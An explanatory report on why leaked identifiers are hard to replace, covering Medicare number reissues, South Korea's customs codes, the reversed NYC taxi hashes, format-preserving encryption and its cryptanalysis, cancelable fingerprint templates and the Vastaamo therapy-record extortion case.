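Clinics often learn that a patient's number has changed when a computer system rejects the old one. Moore warned doctors to expect an "invalid member ID" message. After the WPS breach, Experity, which sells software to urgent-care clinics, reported that eligibility checks were returning "Subscriber Not Found" even when the number matched the scanned card. Stewart noticed more denials for invalid patient identifiers after April 2026. Ritter adds that an insurer may put an application on hold, and may refuse to enrol the customer if she misses its deadline for supplying the new number.

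None of these firms says how many claims are rejected, and all of them sell services to people with such problems. But the problem follows from the design, because if CMS used its mapping to keep accepting old numbers, as it did for everyone during the 2018–2019 transition, a thief's claims would go through too.

CMS compromises by leaving the old number active for a while. After the 2022 and 2024 breaches, it sent letters telling people to keep using their existing card until the new one arrived. Patients need the old number to see a doctor during this grace period, but the thief can use it too. In the WPS case, the thief had already had the numbers for over 15 months before CMS told anyone. Payment tokens need no such grace period because replacements don't have to be mailed.

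Revoking a Medicare number also doesn't remove false claims from the patient's record. In HHS's *CMS Testimony on Combatting Medicare and Medicaid Fraud* (2026), Kim Brandt, CMS's chief operating officer, explained that a claim for a wheelchair that was never delivered stays on the record and can make it harder for the patient to get one later. The patient still has to dispute the old entries after she receives a new number.

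### Looking up the new number

The companies that process Medicare claims offer doctors and hospitals lookup tools on their websites, which a clinic can use when a patient has not brought her new card. Moore recommends such a tool to doctors who get the "invalid member ID" message, and Experity advises clinics to search with the patient's Social Security number.

This tool weakens the revocation it supports. The 2022 and 2024 breaches exposed names, birth dates and Social Security numbers together with Medicare numbers. Those other details stay the same when a Medicare number is replaced, so a thief with the stolen files and access to a clinic's account could use them to look up the new number.

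Criminals misuse the lookup tools, though CMS has not linked this misuse to any of the breaches in the table. In December 2024, the agency asked for comments on whether to restrict those run by outside organisations, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *CMS Seeking Input to Protect Medicare Beneficiary Identifiers* (2024). In early 2026, CMS announced that it would compare the numbers each user looks up with the claims that follow. A clinic that looks up many patients but bills for few of them may lose access.

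That comparison should catch someone who harvests numbers to sell. It is less likely to catch a sham clinic that bills Medicare for every number it looks up, because its lookups would match its claims. To detect that fraud, CMS would have to recognise that the claims themselves are false.

### Scams that imitate the mailing

Before 2026, the advice to Medicare patients was that any caller who talked about a new card was a scammer. The Senior Medicare Patrol's *Medicare Card Scams* lists calls in which someone promises a plastic card, a card with a chip or a card for the new year, and asks for the patient's number. The programme, which helps older people detect fraud, also offers a leaflet titled "You Are NOT Getting a New Medicare Card". Its page now has a note that some people did get new cards in March and April 2026.

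Scammers had already used the 2018 mailing of Medicare cards without Social Security numbers as a pretext to ask people for those numbers. KFF Health News reported that Alfonso Hernandez, 65, of Moreno Valley, California, got a call about the new cards. He refused to give his Social Security number until a "supervisor" came on the line and insisted that the government had to check its records. Hernandez recited the number, and the callers hung up.

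The same thing happened after the 2026 replacement. In *Plastic Medicare Card Scam Returns* (Toni, 2026), a reader describes a call in early June from someone who claimed to be from Medicare and wanted personal details to activate a plastic card. The genuine replacement is paper and needs no activation. New York StateWide Senior Action Council's *Important Change Coming for Some Medicare Beneficiaries* (2026) therefore treats a request to "verify" or "activate" a number as a warning sign.

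People who have learned to distrust such mail may throw away a real card. Others may receive a real card and then believe a scammer who calls. If a patient reads her new number to the caller, CMS has to issue another one. The council's director, Maria Alvarez, suggested in Bruno's report that people phone Medicare to check a new card before they destroy the old one. This is sensible advice, but with 1.3 million cards it could lead to a lot of calls.

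### A separate number for each clinic

Patients give the same Medicare number to every clinic, so when it appears in a false claim, CMS can't tell which clinic leaked it. CMS held two events on the problem in December 2025 and summarised the proposals. One team called Medicare numbers "universal keys" and proposed a different token for each doctor or hospital, a form of domain restriction. If one clinic leaked its token, CMS could cancel that token and the patient could keep using the others. Other popular proposals would create a single-use token for each visit after checking the identities of the patient and doctor.

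These ideas would remove much of the cost of a mass reissue, but they came from a brainstorm. Of the 78 people who attended, 32 worked in technology or cybersecurity and only seven in health care. CMS has not committed to building any of the systems. The single-use design would also need exceptions, because an unconscious patient can't confirm her identity and a laboratory may bill for a blood test without meeting the patient.

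Per-clinic tokens would do little against the fraudsters in Brandt's testimony who offer people small gifts for their Medicare numbers, because those patients hand over the number willingly. Requiring patients to approve each claim might help, provided the fraudsters couldn't get the approval with a gift too.

### Accounts opened with stolen numbers

On May 2, 2025, people began phoning Medicare about letters confirming new online accounts they hadn't opened. CMS investigated and found that intruders had been creating such accounts since 2023, using patients' correct Medicare numbers, last names, birth dates, ZIP codes and coverage start dates. CMS does not know where the intruders got these details.

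The accounts gave the intruders more information than they had started with, including each patient's address, doctors' names, appointment dates, services received and diagnosis codes, which are the standard codes doctors use to record illnesses on bills. If Ines Marlow had been among these patients, a single code could have revealed her diabetes.

CMS closed the accounts, blocked the creation of new ones from foreign internet addresses and began replacing the Medicare numbers. Replacing a number stops an intruder from using the old one to bill Medicare or open another account. The new number protects the account only as long as it stays secret, because the other four details have not changed. Replacement has no effect on what the intruders have already read. CMS knew of no identity fraud that resulted directly from the incident.

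CMS could have reduced the damage by asking for proof that a thief with a list of personal details would lack, such as a code mailed to the patient's address, before showing any account information.

### Why the Social Security number stays the same

The thefts from Medicare's contractors exposed both the Medicare and Social Security numbers of the same people. CMS replaced Medicare numbers. For the Social Security numbers, which normally last for life, victims got free credit monitoring, for 12 months after the WPS theft and 24 months after the Maximus theft.

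The Social Security Administration assigns new numbers only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone still suffers from identity theft after trying the other remedies. It then links the old number to the new one, and banks and credit bureaus may keep records under both. CMS can make a Medicare number useless by refusing to pay claims that use it, but no single body can do this for a Social Security number, because thousands of lenders, employers and state agencies accept it. Some of them still treat knowing the number as evidence of identity.

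In August 2025, Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk built. Nehamas (2025) reviewed a copy for the New York Times article *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says*. Borges alleged that DOGE members had copied the database of every Social Security number ever issued, with names and birth dates, to a cloud server that lacked independent security monitoring. He warned that if criminals got in, the government might have to reissue "every American a new Social Security number at great cost".

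Borges did not allege that anyone had broken in or misused the data. He described the reissue as a possible result of a breach. Emails and memos attached to the complaint support parts of his account. In June the agency's acting security chief described the request as high risk, and a senior official approved it about a week later. In July the chief information officer wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and that he accepted "all risks". The agency disputed the danger. Its spokesman said that the data was stored in a long-standing environment cut off from the internet, that career officials had administrative access with oversight from the security team, and that the agency knew of no compromise.

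There are barely enough unused Social Security numbers to give everyone a new one. Nine digits allow a billion combinations, but the Social Security Administration excludes some, such as those starting with 9, which leaves about 889 million. Nehamas reports that the agency has issued more than 548 million. The remaining 340 million or so would roughly cover the present population, with almost none left for children born later. The agency would probably have to lengthen the number or reuse old ones, and every employer, bank and tax program in the country would have to accept the change.

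### South Korea's customs code

South Korea's resident registration number is about as hard to avoid as the Social Security number, and it reveals more. The first six digits are the holder's birth date, and the seventh indicates sex. Shoppers who ordered goods from abroad once used this number to identify themselves to customs. The customs service created a substitute, the personal customs clearance code, which is the letter P followed by 12 digits and reveals nothing about its holder. Shoppers who worry about their code can request a new one online.

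The code is valuable to others because small parcels for personal use can enter the country duty-free. A trader importing a hundred watches for resale can use the codes of a hundred strangers to declare each watch as a personal purchase. The strangers lose no money directly, and may find out only when they receive notice of a parcel they never ordered.

People reported 16,355 cases of customs code misuse in 2023 and 24,741 in 2024. From January to July 2025 they reported 44,245, a monthly rate about three times that of the year before. Some of this rise could reflect better detection, since only people who notice a strange parcel can report it. But the ability to change a code clearly did not stop thieves from using it. Holders change a code after they discover the misuse, and a trader may need it only once.

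In late November 2025, the online retailer Coupang disclosed a breach affecting tens of millions of customer accounts. Coupang said customs codes had not leaked, but many customers apparently did not rely on this. People made about 420,000 requests for new codes in two days, more than nine times the number of misuse reports in the first seven months of the year.

If Coupang was right, these people replaced codes that nobody had stolen. It was still a reasonable precaution, because the holder only has to spend a few minutes getting a new code and then update her saved details at foreign shops. Medicare patients, by contrast, wait weeks for a new card and may have claims rejected. Because replacing a code is so easy, South Koreans can act on a suspicion before any investigation has established what the thieves took. However, a new code could not undo the exposure of the names, phone numbers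 and delivery addresses that Coupang admitted losing.

In 2026 the customs service added expiry dates and further identity checks. Expiry dates help people who never learn that their code has leaked, because the stolen copy eventually stops working. They don't prevent misuse before then, so the identity checks matter more. With those checks, a trader who wants to use a stranger's code needs matching details about that person as well as the code. After a breach like Coupang's, though, the trader may also be able to buy names, phone numbers and addresses.

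India's Aadhaar Virtual ID gives holders even more control in principle. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and it normally stays the same for life. Since 2018, holders have been able to generate a 16-digit substitute to give to a bank or phone company. Generating a new one disables the previous one, and nobody can calculate the Aadhaar number from either. There is little evidence of widespread use, and the design probably discourages it. Holders have to know that the Virtual ID exists and create it themselves, while their Aadhaar number is already on their card and most offices are used to asking for it. Medicare avoided this problem by sending everyone the substitute and then refusing the old number.

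## New York taxi records and other surrogates that could be reversed

The US government generates Medicare numbers at random, so a thief who has one can't calculate the Social Security number it replaced. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission also wanted to hide the identity numbers of taxis and their drivers, but it calculated the surrogates from the real numbers, and an engineer reversed them in an hour or two.

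### The taxi trips

In 2014 Chris Whong obtained the commission's trip records for 2013 through a freedom of information request and put them online. The files recorded the time and place of each pickup and drop-off for more than 173 million trips. Two columns held 32-character codes in place of the driver's licence number and the medallion number, which identifies the taxi and appears on its roof sign.

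A Reddit user noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, recognised that driver's code as the hash of the character "0" under MD5, a public hash function. The busy driver was therefore a data error, probably a zero entered where licence numbers were missing. The match also revealed that the commission had used MD5 to make all the other drivers' codes.

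Nobody can easily run MD5 backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on every number that might have gone in. The medallion formats that Pandurangan lists allow this many:

| Format | Example | Possible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, letter, two digits | 5X55 | 10 × 26 × 100 = 26,000 |
| Two letters, three digits | XX555 | 26 × 26 × 1,000 = 676,000 |
| Three letters, three digits | XXX555 | 26 × 26 × 26 × 1,000 = 17,576,000 |
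| Total | | 18,278,000 |

Pandurangan used a shortcut that gave about 19 million candidates, and added about 3 million possible licence numbers. His computer hashed all 22 million in under two minutes, which gave him a table matching each hash to its original number. He then used the table and about ten rented computers to fill in the real numbers for every trip within an hour.

Public records link the licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could now add up what a named driver had earned, or guess where he lived from where his shifts ended.

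The commission could not revoke the codes, because people were already sharing copies of the files. Giving every taxi and driver a new number would not have helped either, since the 2013 trips could still have been linked to the drivers' names.

### Why a better hash would not have helped

Pandurangan's method works against any function that anyone can run, provided the list of possible inputs is short enough to try. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* correctly called MD5 "notoriously weak", but the method didn't rely on that weakness. Cryptographers distrust MD5 mainly because they can construct two different inputs with the same hash.

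A slower hash function would have made the surrogates take longer to reverse. If each hash took a second, one computer would need about 212 days to hash the 18,278,000 medallion numbers. With 212 computers, the job would take about a day, which someone who wants a city's taxi records could afford.

The commission had also hashed the numbers without a salt, a random string that a program adds to the input before hashing it. A salt stops attackers from reusing a table that someone else has built, but if the salt is public, they can include it in each guess and build their own table. A long, secret salt would have prevented outsiders from testing guesses, but it would then have been a secret key.

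A card number whose first six and last four digits are visible leaves far fewer candidates than the medallions did. The six hidden digits have 1,000,000 possible combinations, but the card's last digit is a check digit. To catch typing errors, issuers choose it so that a simple sum over all 16 digits is a multiple of ten. Once an attacker has guessed five of the hidden digits, only one value of the sixth makes the sum work. That leaves 100,000 candidates, which Pandurangan's computer could hash in about half a second.

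Pandurangan suggested two better methods. The commission could have assigned each taxi and driver a random number and used it throughout the files, which requires a table of pairs like the pharmacy's vault. Or it could have encrypted the original numbers with a secret key, without needing a table.

### Encryption that keeps the format

Payment companies call tokenization without a table "vaultless tokenization." It often relies on format-preserving encryption, whose output has the same length and character set as its input. Ordinary encryption of a nine-digit Social Security number can produce a result too long for a database column that accepts only nine digits. Format-preserving encryption produces another nine-digit number, so old software doesn't have to be modified to store it. Durak and Vaudenay wrote in *Generic Round-Function-Recovery Attacks for Feistel Networks over Small Domains*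 that companies were using the technique "massively" for card numbers. At least one tool that hides personal data in prompts to language models also uses it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies, approved a method called FF1 in 2016. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), a draft revision of the 2016 standard, describes the method. FF1 uses a Feistel structure, which scrambles one half of a number using the other half and then swaps the two.

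Suppose a processor wants to encrypt the middle six digits of Ines Marlow's card number, 4000 0012 3456 7890, and leave the rest readable. With made-up values for the scrambling, the first round would go like this:

1. FF1 splits 123456 into 123 and 456.
2. It feeds 456 into a scrambling function, along with the secret key and the number of the round. Suppose the result ends in 701.
3. It adds 701 to 123 and keeps the last three digits, which gives 824.
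4. It swaps the halves, so 456 is now on the left and 824 on the right.

The next round uses 824 to scramble 456. After ten rounds, FF1 joins the halves into six new digits, say 905318, and the surrogate is 4000 0090 5318 7890.

Whoever holds the key can undo each round. To reverse the first round, the processor feeds 456 into the function again, gets 701, and subtracts it from 824 to recover 123. The scrambling function never has to run backwards, so FF1 can build it from AES, the standard US cipher.

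A thief who copies the surrogate still knows that only 100,000 card numbers fit the visible digits. If the surrogate were a hash, he could test each number on his own computer. FF1 prevents this because he can't compute the surrogates without the key. He could still try the numbers in online shops, but that is slow and the bank can see the attempts.

### The tweak and the minimum size

Dworkin and Mouha use a database of 100 million cards to show the risk of encrypting only six digits. The middle six digits can take a million values, so about 100 cards will share each value. If FF1 encrypts them all in the same way, those 100 cards will also share the same encrypted digits. A thief who learns the real number of one card can then read the other 99 numbers.

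To prevent this, FF1 accepts a tweak, an extra input that changes the result but need not be secret. The processor can use each card's ten visible digits as the tweak. Two cards with the same middle digits then almost certainly get different surrogates, and learning which digits one surrogate replaces reveals nothing about the other.

Tweaks don't fully solve the problem of small sets. Suppose a hospital encrypts patients' ages, from 0 to 99, with a single tweak. An intruder who learns the ages of a few hundred patients from another source can match nearly every age to its surrogate, and then read the rest of the column without breaking the cipher. Dworkin and Mouha see this as the underlying weakness of format-preserving encryption, since an attacker "may plausibly compromise a significant fraction of the domain" (the set of possible inputs).

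The 2016 standard required at least 100 possible inputs and recommended a million. The 2025 draft makes a million the minimum. Six-digit numbers just meet that minimum, but four-digit PINs, five-digit ZIP codes and four-letter codes fall short. Where a database allows longer fields, the operator can enlarge the set of possible inputs by adding fixed zeros to the value before encrypting it.

### How FF3 failed

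NIST considered three methods and has now rejected two. The National Security Agency warned that one of them, FF2, was weaker than its designers had claimed. NIST's own cryptographers confirmed this, and NIST removed FF2 before publishing the standard. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016) then approved FF1 and FF3.

The first attacks on the two approved methods, FF1 and FF3, were mostly of theoretical interest. In *Message-recovery attacks on Feistel-based Format Preserving Encryption*, Bellare, Hoang and Tessaro (2016) recovered messages using about 2 million examples for FF3 and 34 million for FF1. Their messages had only 16 possible values, far below even the standard's original minimum of 100.

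FF3 also had a flaw. It combined the tweak with the round number in a way that let an attacker who could choose tweaks make two encryptions run the same rounds in a different order. The attacker could then compare the results and attack half of the cipher at a time. Durak and Vaudenay published such an attack in 2017, and NIST posted a notice about it that April. Their attack took about 2⁵⁰ operations, or roughly a quadrillion, to recover encrypted six-digit PINs. Hoang, Miller and Trieu (2019), in *Attacks Only Get Better*, cut this to about 2³⁰, or a billion, which a laptop can do easily. They estimated that encrypted Social Security numbers would take about 2⁵⁰.

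NIST tried to repair FF3 by shortening its 64-bit tweak. Durak and Vaudenay had suggested 48 bits, but FF3's designers settled on 56 after consulting them, and NIST introduced the result as FF3-1 in a 2019 draft of *Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. Beyne (2021), in *Linear Cryptanalysis of FF3-1 and FEA*, found a further weakness in how the cipher uses the tweak. With a million possible inputs, an attacker who has about 17 million encryptions can recover half of a message noticeably more often than by chance. Beyne also broke two South Korean standards.

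*Three Third Generation Attacks on the Format Preserving Encryption* (2021) showed that using one key for several kinds of data is dangerous. It used encryptions from sets of different sizes under the same key to tell FF3 and FF3-1 apart from an ideal cipher. A company that encrypts both phone numbers and card numbers should therefore use a different key for each.

Besides computing time, Beyne's attack requires millions of encryptions under many different tweaks, so the most likely attacker is an intruder who can send requests to the tokenization service itself. A service that limits unusual volumes of requests might notice the intruder, but a company would be unwise to depend on this when FF1 is available. For FF1 with a million possible inputs, Dworkin and Mouha estimate that recovering one message takes at least 2⁷⁷ examples, more than any service will ever produce.

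The 2025 draft drops FF3. It also forbids floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to handle fractions, because rounding errors had caused a bug in Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library. Public comments closed in April 2025. In spring 2026, NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* still listed the revision as a draft, so the 2016 version, which approves FF3, remained the final standard. Because "NIST-approved" could still mean FF3, anyone buying a vaultless system should ask for FF1 by name.

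FF1 would be the only approved method left. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) asked NIST to open a competition for new methods. That seems reasonable, because companies would have no approved alternative if someone found a serious flaw in FF1.

### Replacing a key and replacing a row

Suppose the pharmacy's processor has replaced its vault with FF1, and a thief copies the pharmacy's database. He can't recover the card number from the surrogate 4000 0090 5318 7890. But the processor can't cancel that surrogate as easily as the vault's operator cancelled q7Rk20fXw93e, because there is no row to delete, and the same key, tweak and card number always produce the same surrogate.

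The processor could add a version number to the tweak, give Ines a second version of her token and refuse the first. It would then have to store each customer's current version in a small table. Vaultless tokenization was meant to eliminate this kind of table, though this one would contain no card numbers.

A leaked key is much worse because the thief can read every surrogate the processor ever made with it, including those in old backups and in databases that other thieves copied years ago. Switching to a new key protects only the surrogates made afterward. Anyone with the old key can still read any old surrogates they obtain, so banks would have to replace the cards.

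A thief who copies the vault gets only the pairs of surrogates and original values stored there at the time, so a random surrogate is safe from later thefts once the operator has deleted its row and the backups have expired.

Changing the key is also disruptive. Even if only one customer's surrogate was at risk, the processor has to decrypt every surrogate with the old key, encrypt the card number with the new one, and replace the surrogate in every database that holds it. In the meantime, some databases hold old surrogates and others new ones, and a 16-digit surrogate has no room for a label that identifies its key. A program that uses the wrong key gets a different number in the right format instead of an error message. The check digit catches about nine in ten of these wrong numbers, but the rest look like real card numbers and might belong to someone else.

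A key is easier to guard than a vault, although its theft does more lasting damage. An FF1 key is 16 to 32 bytes long, and a company can lock it in a dedicated device that encrypts and decrypts but never releases the key. A vault with 100 million rows needs backups and synchronized copies in several data centres. A key is probably the better choice for a test database that programmers will delete within a week, and a vault for surrogates that a company may have to cancel individually, such as those for stored payment cards.

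### Linking records without the mapping

Even with random surrogates and a table that nobody could steal, the taxi records would have revealed a good deal, because each taxi would have kept the same surrogate all year. Pandurangan points out that analysts often need this consistency to follow one taxi or user over time.

Suppose someone saw a neighbour get into a taxi at a particular corner at 11.40 one night. The time and place might match only one trip in the files, which would tell him where the neighbour went and what the fare was. He could then use the taxi's surrogate to find every other trip it made that year. He would not need the medallion number for either search.

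Pandurangan thought New York was probably dense enough to make individual passengers hard to find, but others soon found some. Gawker reported on celebrities' rides and tips, and MetaFilter's *Taxis, Rainbows and Stars* (2014) described an essay that used clusters of trips to track private individuals. In discussing format-preserving encryption, Dworkin and Mouha similarly warn that disguising the personal details in a database doesn't necessarily stop others from identifying the people in it. They cite research on credit card records.

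The pharmacy could have the same problem. Suppose it gives an outside analyst a file of 1,000 orders, with random surrogates for both customers and medicines. Six of the rows are:

| Date | Customer | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | C41 | D4 |
| 3 March | C77 | K7 |
| 19 March | C41 | V9 |
| 19 March | C58 | K7 |
| 2 April | C41 | D4 |
| 2 April | C77 | K7 |

The analyst lives next door to Ines Marlow and remembers that the pharmacy's courier came on 3 March and 19 March. If C41 is the only customer with orders on both dates, C41 is Ines, and the analyst can pick out all her other orders.

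He still has to work out what D4 is. He counts the orders for each medicine in the whole file and finds that K7 makes up 41 per cent and D4 11 per cent. If a published sales report gives insulin about 11 per cent of the market and no other medicine a similar share, D4 is very likely insulin. This method, called a frequency attack, works best when a few values are much more common than others. It works poorly for card numbers, because each card is unique and nobody publishes how often its owner shops.

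The analyst has learned of Ines's diabetes without touching the vault, and replacing C41 and D4 afterwards won't undo that.

### The price of fresh surrogates

The pharmacy could have prevented both steps by drawing new surrogates for every order. The analyst would then know that Ines was one of the customers on 3 March, but he couldn't connect that order to the one on 19 March. He also couldn't count the orders for each medicine, because every insulin order would have a different surrogate. FF1 can also produce new surrogates for every order if the processor adds an order number to the tweak and keeps that number to restore the original data.

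However, the file would then be useless for much of what the pharmacy wanted from it. An honest analyst couldn't tell 1,000 customers with one order each from 100 customers with ten. He couldn't spot someone who orders the same medicine twice in a week, or two medicines that are dangerous together. The vault would also be larger. If a million customers each ordered once a month, it would need 12 million customer entries a year instead of one million.

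A common compromise is to keep surrogates the same within one session or file and change them for the next. An analyst could study a month of orders but couldn't use the surrogates to match customers in March's file with those in April's. A support agent, human or AI, could follow Ines through one conversation, but a saved note about C41 would be useless in the next session unless the software that holds the mapping translated it. To do that, the software would have to keep the old mappings, and a thief who stole them could link the sessions again.

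The compromise also gives little protection during a very long session. In the taxi files, a surrogate that changed every day would have hidden a driver's yearly income but still linked all the trips of a single shift, perhaps including the last one home.

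## Fingerprints, therapy notes and coded comments that no issuer can replace

New York's taxi commission could have given each taxi a random number and replaced it after a leak. Surrogates can also protect a fingerprint, or what a patient has told her therapist, before a leak, but no issuer can replace either one afterwards.

### 5.6 million people's fingerprints

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had copied its records of background checks on federal employees and contractors. The theft exposed the Social Security numbers and other details of 21.5 million people. OPM first estimated that the files held the fingerprints of about 1.1 million of those people. That September, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed, it raised the estimate to about 5.6 million (OPM, 2015).

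The agency offered all the victims free identity-theft protection, which is some help if a thief opens an account in someone's name, but it had nothing comparable for the fingerprints. Federal experts thought criminals could do little with them at the time but conceded that this might change as technology improved. A working group that included the FBI was to study the danger. The Independent's *OPM says 5.6 million fingerprints stolen* pointed out that people can change a password, and even a Social Security number, but not a fingerprint.

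A stolen fingerprint can be used to gain access or to learn about the person it came from. A thief who makes a convincing copy might unlock a phone or an office door, but the owner of the door can end that risk by no longer accepting fingerprints. A foreign border officer could also compare a traveller's prints with the stolen file and learn that this supposed tourist once went through a US background check, and no American agency can prevent that.

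### Storing a distorted fingerprint

In 2001 Nalini Ratha and colleagues at IBM proposed a way to make stored fingerprints replaceable, now known as cancelable biometrics. The system distorts each fingerprint in a repeatable way and keeps only the distorted version. After a leak, it switches to a different distortion.

A hash would not work here, because a finger never lands on the reader exactly the same way twice and any difference in the input gives a completely different hash. Ordinary encryption protects the stored copy, but the system has to decrypt it for every comparison. The distortion therefore has to keep two scans of one finger similar enough to compare.

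Suppose Ines Marlow's gym opens its door with a fingerprint reader. A simple version of the scheme would run as follows:

1. **Scan.** The reader finds the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits, perhaps 30 of them, and notes their positions. This list is the template.
2. **Transform.** The software lays a grid of 64 squares over the print and moves the contents of each square somewhere else, following a table that belongs to the gym. The table sends both square 5 and square 22 to square 40, and pairs up all the other squares in the same way.
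3. **Storage.** The gym keeps the moved points and discards the scan.
4. **Matching.** On Ines's next visit, the software moves the points of the new scan with the same table and compares the result with the stored points. It never has to move them back.
5. **Revocation.** If someone steals the templates, the gym draws up a new table and Ines puts her finger on the reader again. The stolen template no longer matches anything at the gym.

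The last step takes more work than revoking a payment token. The gym kept no originals to make new templates from, so every member has to come back and be scanned again.

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric data, sets out what such a scheme should achieve. Irreversibility means nobody can recover the original from the stored template. A thief who has both the gym's template and its table knows only that a point in square 40 came from square 5 or square 22. With 30 points, there are about a billion (2³⁰) possible originals, although he can rule out many because the ridges of real fingers flow in regular patterns. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether templates in two databases come from the same finger, so the gym and Ines's clinic need different tables. Renewability means the gym can issue a new template for the same finger and refuse the old one.

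### What the distortion costs, and how attackers undo it

Rearranging the squares makes the fingerprint reader less accurate. On Monday, one of Ines's points may lie just inside square 5. On Tuesday she presses a little harder and it lands a millimetre away, in square 6, whose contents the table sends to the far side of the grid. An ordinary matcher would ignore a millimetre's difference, but this one fails to match the point. The gym can then either turn away more members or relax the matching rule and let in more strangers. Larger squares would lose fewer points at the edges, but a thief would have fewer possible originals to sort through. Ratha's group later tried a smooth distortion, like crumpling a sheet, which lost less accuracy than the grid.

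Some published accuracy figures have been misleadingly high. A method called BioHashing mixes the fingerprint with a random number that the user carries on a card or device, and early tests reported almost no errors. In 2006 Adams Kong and colleagues showed that these tests assumed an impostor would never have the user's number. The low error rates came mostly from that number, and when an impostor had it, the method was less accurate than ordinary matching.

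A thief with two distorted copies of a fingerprint can also learn more than either copy reveals alone. Suppose he steals Ines's templates and the tables from both the gym and the clinic. From the gym's table, he learns that a certain point came from square 5 or square 22. From the clinic's table, he learns that the same point came from square 5 or square 51, so it must have come from square 5. He first has to match the points in the two templates, which is easier because each point keeps its position within its square. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on several published schemes.

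For the same reason, the gym can't keep revoking templates forever. Unlike a random payment token, each distorted template that leaks with its table reveals a little more of the original. Keeping the tables secret prevents this, but the tables then need the same protection as an encryption key.

The method also does not protect against a leak of the fingerprint itself. Someone who gets the image from a government file, or lifts a print from a glass, can make a silicone copy of the finger. The gym's reader will distort the copy's pattern with the newest table, just as it does Ines's own, and the two will match. The gym can stop this only with a reader that can tell silicone from skin. Ines could enrol another finger, but background checks generally take all ten, so a leaked file would probably include that one too.

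Cancelable templates would not have suited the background checks in any case, because investigators check an applicant's prints against the FBI's criminal records, and a print distorted with one agency's private table would match nothing there. Such checks need the real pattern at least once, but the government may not have needed to keep it for years afterwards in the archive where the prints turned up in September 2015.

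### The theft of therapy notes in Finland

Vastaamo was a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy centres. Poor security left its patient database open to the internet between November 2017 and March 2019 (Hård af Segerstad, 2026, *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*). Intruders first got in around November 2018. According to the company's account in HIPAA Journal, the records held names, identity numbers, visit dates and whatever the therapists had typed in, which could include session notes and care plans.

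In autumn 2020 a blackmailer demanded about 450,000 euros in bitcoin from the company. When it didn't pay, he started publishing patients' records, about a hundred a day, and then wrote to the patients. Meri-Tuuli Auer found his email in her spam folder, with her full name and identity number in it. He threatened to publish her therapy notes unless she paid 200 euros within 24 hours, or 500 euros after that. Correio Braziliense's *Um hacker roubou as anotações da minha terapeuta* (2026), a BBC report in Portuguese, tells her story. She had talked to her therapist about her drinking and about a relationship she had kept secret from her family, with a much older man when she was 18. After the email, she took sick leave and shut herself in at home.

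Paying would not have protected her, because the blackmailer had put the whole database online before he wrote to the patients. An unknown number of people read or copied it, and the notes have circulated ever since.

A Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crimes in April 2024, finding that he had published the data of about 33,000 people. *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen* (Maaseudun Tulevaisuus) lists 20 counts of aggravated extortion, 20,746 counts of attempted aggravated extortion and 9,231 counts of spreading private information. In February 2026 the appeal court lengthened his sentence from six years and three months to six years and 11 months. In July the Supreme Court (Korkein oikeus, 2026) refused him leave to appeal, which made the sentence final.

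Finland could replace one item in the stolen records, the patient's identity code. After the breach, its government sped up a law that lets people change their codes when they face a high risk of identity theft. A new code makes it harder to borrow money in a patient's name, but it doesn't make the stolen therapy notes private again.

The Finnish regulator concluded that Vastaamo must have known by March 2019 that the patient data had disappeared and might be in an attacker's hands, about a year and a half before it reported the attack. The regulator fined the company 608,000 euros for this delay and for its missing safeguards, according to the EDPB's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022). By then Vastaamo was bankrupt, and fines are paid last in a bankruptcy, so it is doubtful that anyone collected much. An earlier warning would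 have let patients watch for fraud and prepare their families, but the only thing they could have cancelled was their identity code.

### Names in one database and notes in another

A Finnish district court convicted Vastaamo's former chief executive because the company had neither pseudonymised nor encrypted its patient data. An appeal court acquitted him in December 2025. Hård af Segerstad explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mentions pseudonymisation and encryption only as examples of suitable measures, and Finnish health law did not require them at the time. The appeal court thought these rules were too vague to support a criminal conviction. The acquittal was not yet final when Hård af Segerstad wrote in January 2026. Fines and compensation claims remain possible without a crime.

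It is worth asking what the missing measure would have done. Suppose Ines Marlow sees a therapist at a company that keeps two databases. The first one pairs her name, address, email and identity number with the code P5083. The second contains only codes, dates and notes:

| Code | Visit | Note |
|---|---|---|
| P5083 | 14 September | Teaches the only cello class in Harrow Bay. Drinking before lessons since the divorce in May. Sister doesn't know. |

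A thief who copies only the second database can't write to Ines, because he has neither her name nor her email address. Vastaamo kept these details beside the notes. Have I Been Pwned's *Vastaamo Data Breach* counts about 30,000 email addresses in the stolen data, which the blackmailer could use to contact patients. Separate storage would also have kept a neighbour from searching the published files for a patient's name.

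Keeping names and notes in separate databases works only if one break-in does not open both. The administrator account on Vastaamo's system reportedly had no password, and an intruder with similar access to both databases could have joined them in minutes. Therapists also need to see the name and the notes together, so some program has to combine them. A thief who takes over that program gets whole records, as he would with a card vault.

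Even if the first database is safe, the note can identify Ines. Anyone in Harrow Bay knows who teaches the cello. The visit dates are also a clue, like the courier's dates in the pharmacy's order file, because a colleague may remember which afternoons she was away. These details are ordinary and public. The secret that could harm her is her drinking, which identifies nobody by itself. A careful clerk could replace "cello" and "Harrow Bay" and leave the drinking in, since the therapist needs it, but her sister would probably still recognise her from the rest. No rule can list every such detail in advance.

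### Finding a person from a description

Until recently, only someone who knew Ines, or an investigator with hours to spend, could have identified her from such a note. Language models have made the search much easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, measured how well AI agents could find the real person behind a pseudonymous online profile.

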